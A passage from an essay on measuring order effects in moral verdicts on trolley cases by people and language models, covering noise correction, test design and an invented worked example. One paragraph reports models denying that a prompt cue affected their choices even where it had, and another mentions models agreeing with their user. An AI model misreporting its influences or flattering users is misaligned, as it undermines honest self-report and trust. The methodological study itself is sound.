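Swapping the answer options or putting an unrelated case first doesn't change the case being judged. But putting Push before Switch may give judges something relevant to consider, so even good judges could give different first answers to Switch depending on the order. It is reasonable to require the same verdicts in either order only for final verdicts, which everyone gives after considering both cases. Even then, the requirement is not reasonable where an earlier verdict properly binds the judge, as it may bind a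 hospital's ethicist.

### Subtracting random variation

Suppose a model judges each case "permissible" 90% of the time and "wrong" 10% of the time, whatever the order. Two independent runs on the same case will disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A researcher who runs the model once in each order should therefore expect 18% of verdicts to change, even though order has no effect.

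The obvious correction is to subtract the repeat-run disagreement. If the model answers "wrong" with probability p in one order and q in the other, then

- runs in different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- runs in the same order disagree with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), on average over the two orders
- the difference between these is (p − q)².

Subtracting the average disagreement within each order from the disagreement between orders leaves the square of the shift. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.1 in the first order and 0.3 in the second. Runs in different orders then disagree 34% of the time. Repeated runs disagree 18% of the time in the first order and 42% in the second, or 30% on average. The difference is 4%, or 0.04, and its square root is 0.2, so order has shifted the model's answers by 20 percentage points. A researcher should report that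 shift directly, as well as the number of changed verdicts, because the 4% understates it. She also has to repeat both orders. If she repeated only the first, she would attribute 16% to order instead of 4%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did measure self-consistency, by running each unaltered post three times. The three verdicts differed in 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 8.3% across the four models. They conclude that surface edits, which changed 7.5% of verdicts, largely stayed within this noise. But they counted a verdict as changed if one new answer differed from the most common of the three original answers, and random variation causes that less often than it causes disagreement among three runs. For the model that answers "permissible" 90% of the time, three runs disagree 27% of the time, while a new run departs from the majority of three only about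 12% of the time. Surface edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, which exceeds even its 3.9% rate of disagreement among three runs, so they probably had a small real effect, at least on that model. The point-of-view figure is well above the three-run disagreement rate for every model.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing how often models make each choice instead of counting changed answers. The models repeatedly chose which of two groups of people to save, among other tasks. Rerunning the same prompts changed the choice rates by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, while adding a short cue in favour of one group changed them by 12 to 18 points.

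Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem. Norman and colleagues cite studies where models repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% at a temperature of one. At zero, a model tends to give the more probable answer. If order moved the probability of "wrong" from 0.49 to 0.51, the model would reverse its verdict every time, but a larger shift, from 0.1 to 0.4, would not change it. The repeat runs should also take place at about the same time as the others. When Huang sent identical prompts to GPT-5.6 Luna about two weeks apart, roughly 86% of the answers matched, and the rest could have differed because of randomness or a change in the service.

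A test of people also has to correct for the fact that some of their verdicts change from one week to the next, even when the order stays the same. Researchers could question everyone twice, several weeks apart, and give half of them the same order again and the other half the opposite order. Both halves would have similar memories of their earlier answers, so a higher rate of change among those given the opposite order would suggest an order effect.

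### The parts of the test

A test for philosophers, lay people and language models could combine these elements:

1. Participants judge each case in turn, then see all the cases and their answers together and can change any of them. Researchers record the first answers but compare the final ones.
2. The case before Switch is sometimes relevant to it, as Push is, and sometimes irrelevant, such as one about a broken promise to attend a dinner.
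3. Some participants, or some runs of a model, repeat the same order, which gives the rate of disagreement to subtract.
4. Where verdicts differ between orders, researchers reveal both and ask the judge whether she stands by the difference and why.
5. The questionnaire includes cases with agreed answers, some clearly wrong and some clearly permissible.

The irrelevant case helps to identify what changed a verdict. If people judge Switch as harshly after judging a broken promise as they do after judging Push, they haven't learned anything about killing from Push and may just have become stricter.

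Asking judges whether order influenced them would be of little use, because a model's denial is weak evidence that it was unaffected. Blandfort and colleagues asked models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice, and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of trials from conditions where a cue had backfired, pushing choices significantly in the opposite direction, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials may have been true, because a cue can shift the overall rate without changing every answer.

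It would be better to ask which verdict the judge now accepts, and why. If Ruth says that Push made her notice that flipping the switch kills somebody, that is a reason for the harsher verdict in both orders, so she should give that verdict in both. A judge who still defends different verdicts needs a reason why order itself matters, such as a duty to treat later patients like earlier ones. The reveal could also influence the answer, especially from a model that tends to agree with its user. Researchers could guard against this by swapping which verdict they attribute to which order in half of the trials. A judge with a good reason about the case itself should favour the same verdict either way.

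The agreed cases identify a judge who permits everything. Researchers can add pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, such as Switch and a version in which the five figures on the main track are dummies, so that diverting the boxcar would kill someone without saving anyone. The pairs should vary several kinds of fact, because a judge who is sensitive to one kind may not be sensitive to another. The models that Chen and colleagues tested detected changes more often when a claim was broadened to cover more situations than when it was made more emphatic.

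### An invented judge takes the test

The figures in this example are invented. A language model judges Switch and Push many times in each order, then judges Switch with the broken promise in place of Push. The table compares the model with the judge who always answers "permissible". Half of the agreed cases are clearly wrong and half clearly permissible.

| Measure | Invented model | Always "permissible" |
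|---|---|---|
| First answer to Switch is "wrong": Switch first, Push first | 20%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Final answer to Switch is "wrong": Switch first, Push first | 30%, 40% | 0%, 0% |
| Final answer to Switch is "wrong": Switch first, broken promise first | 20%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Final verdicts on Switch differ between opposite orders of Switch and Push | 46% | 0% |
| Final verdicts on Switch differ between runs in the same order | 45% | 0% |
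| Agreed cases answered correctly | 96% | 50% |
| Verdict changes when a relevant fact does | 90% | 0% |

The judge who permits everything does at least as well as the model on every measure of order, and only the last two rows show that she isn't judging the cases.

An experimenter who recorded only the model's first answers would report a 30-point order effect on Switch, but the effect is 10 points after revision. Considering Push, in either order, raises the share of "wrong" answers from 20% to an average of 35%, which could be a reasonable response to a relevant case. Considering the broken promise has no effect, so the model hasn't just become stricter.

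The researchers then show the model 200 pairs of opposite final verdicts. In 170 pairs it settles on "permissible", on the grounds that the death is a side effect, and it does so equally often when they swap the orders. In 20 it settles on "wrong", and in 10 it keeps both verdicts without giving a reason for the difference. So the model mostly rejects the remaining order effect once it sees both verdicts.

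Of the 46% of verdicts that change between orders, 45 points are disagreement that would also appear between repeat runs in the same order. The 10-point shift between orders adds only one point (0.10² = 0.01), so the raw figure would overstate the order effect. The model's more serious fault is that its answers to Switch vary even when the order stays the same. If flipping the switch is either wrong or permissible, at least 35% of its final answers are mistaken, whereas the shift alone guarantees errors in only 5%. A hospital could give every family the same answer by taking the majority over many runs, which is "permissible" in both orders, but the model's success on agreed cases wouldn't show that this answer is correct.

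A researcher needs about 350 answers in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 30% to 40%. That many answers are easy to collect from a model. The 2015 experiment had only 99 ethics specialists, and a test of that size could reliably detect only shifts of about 27 percentage points or more.
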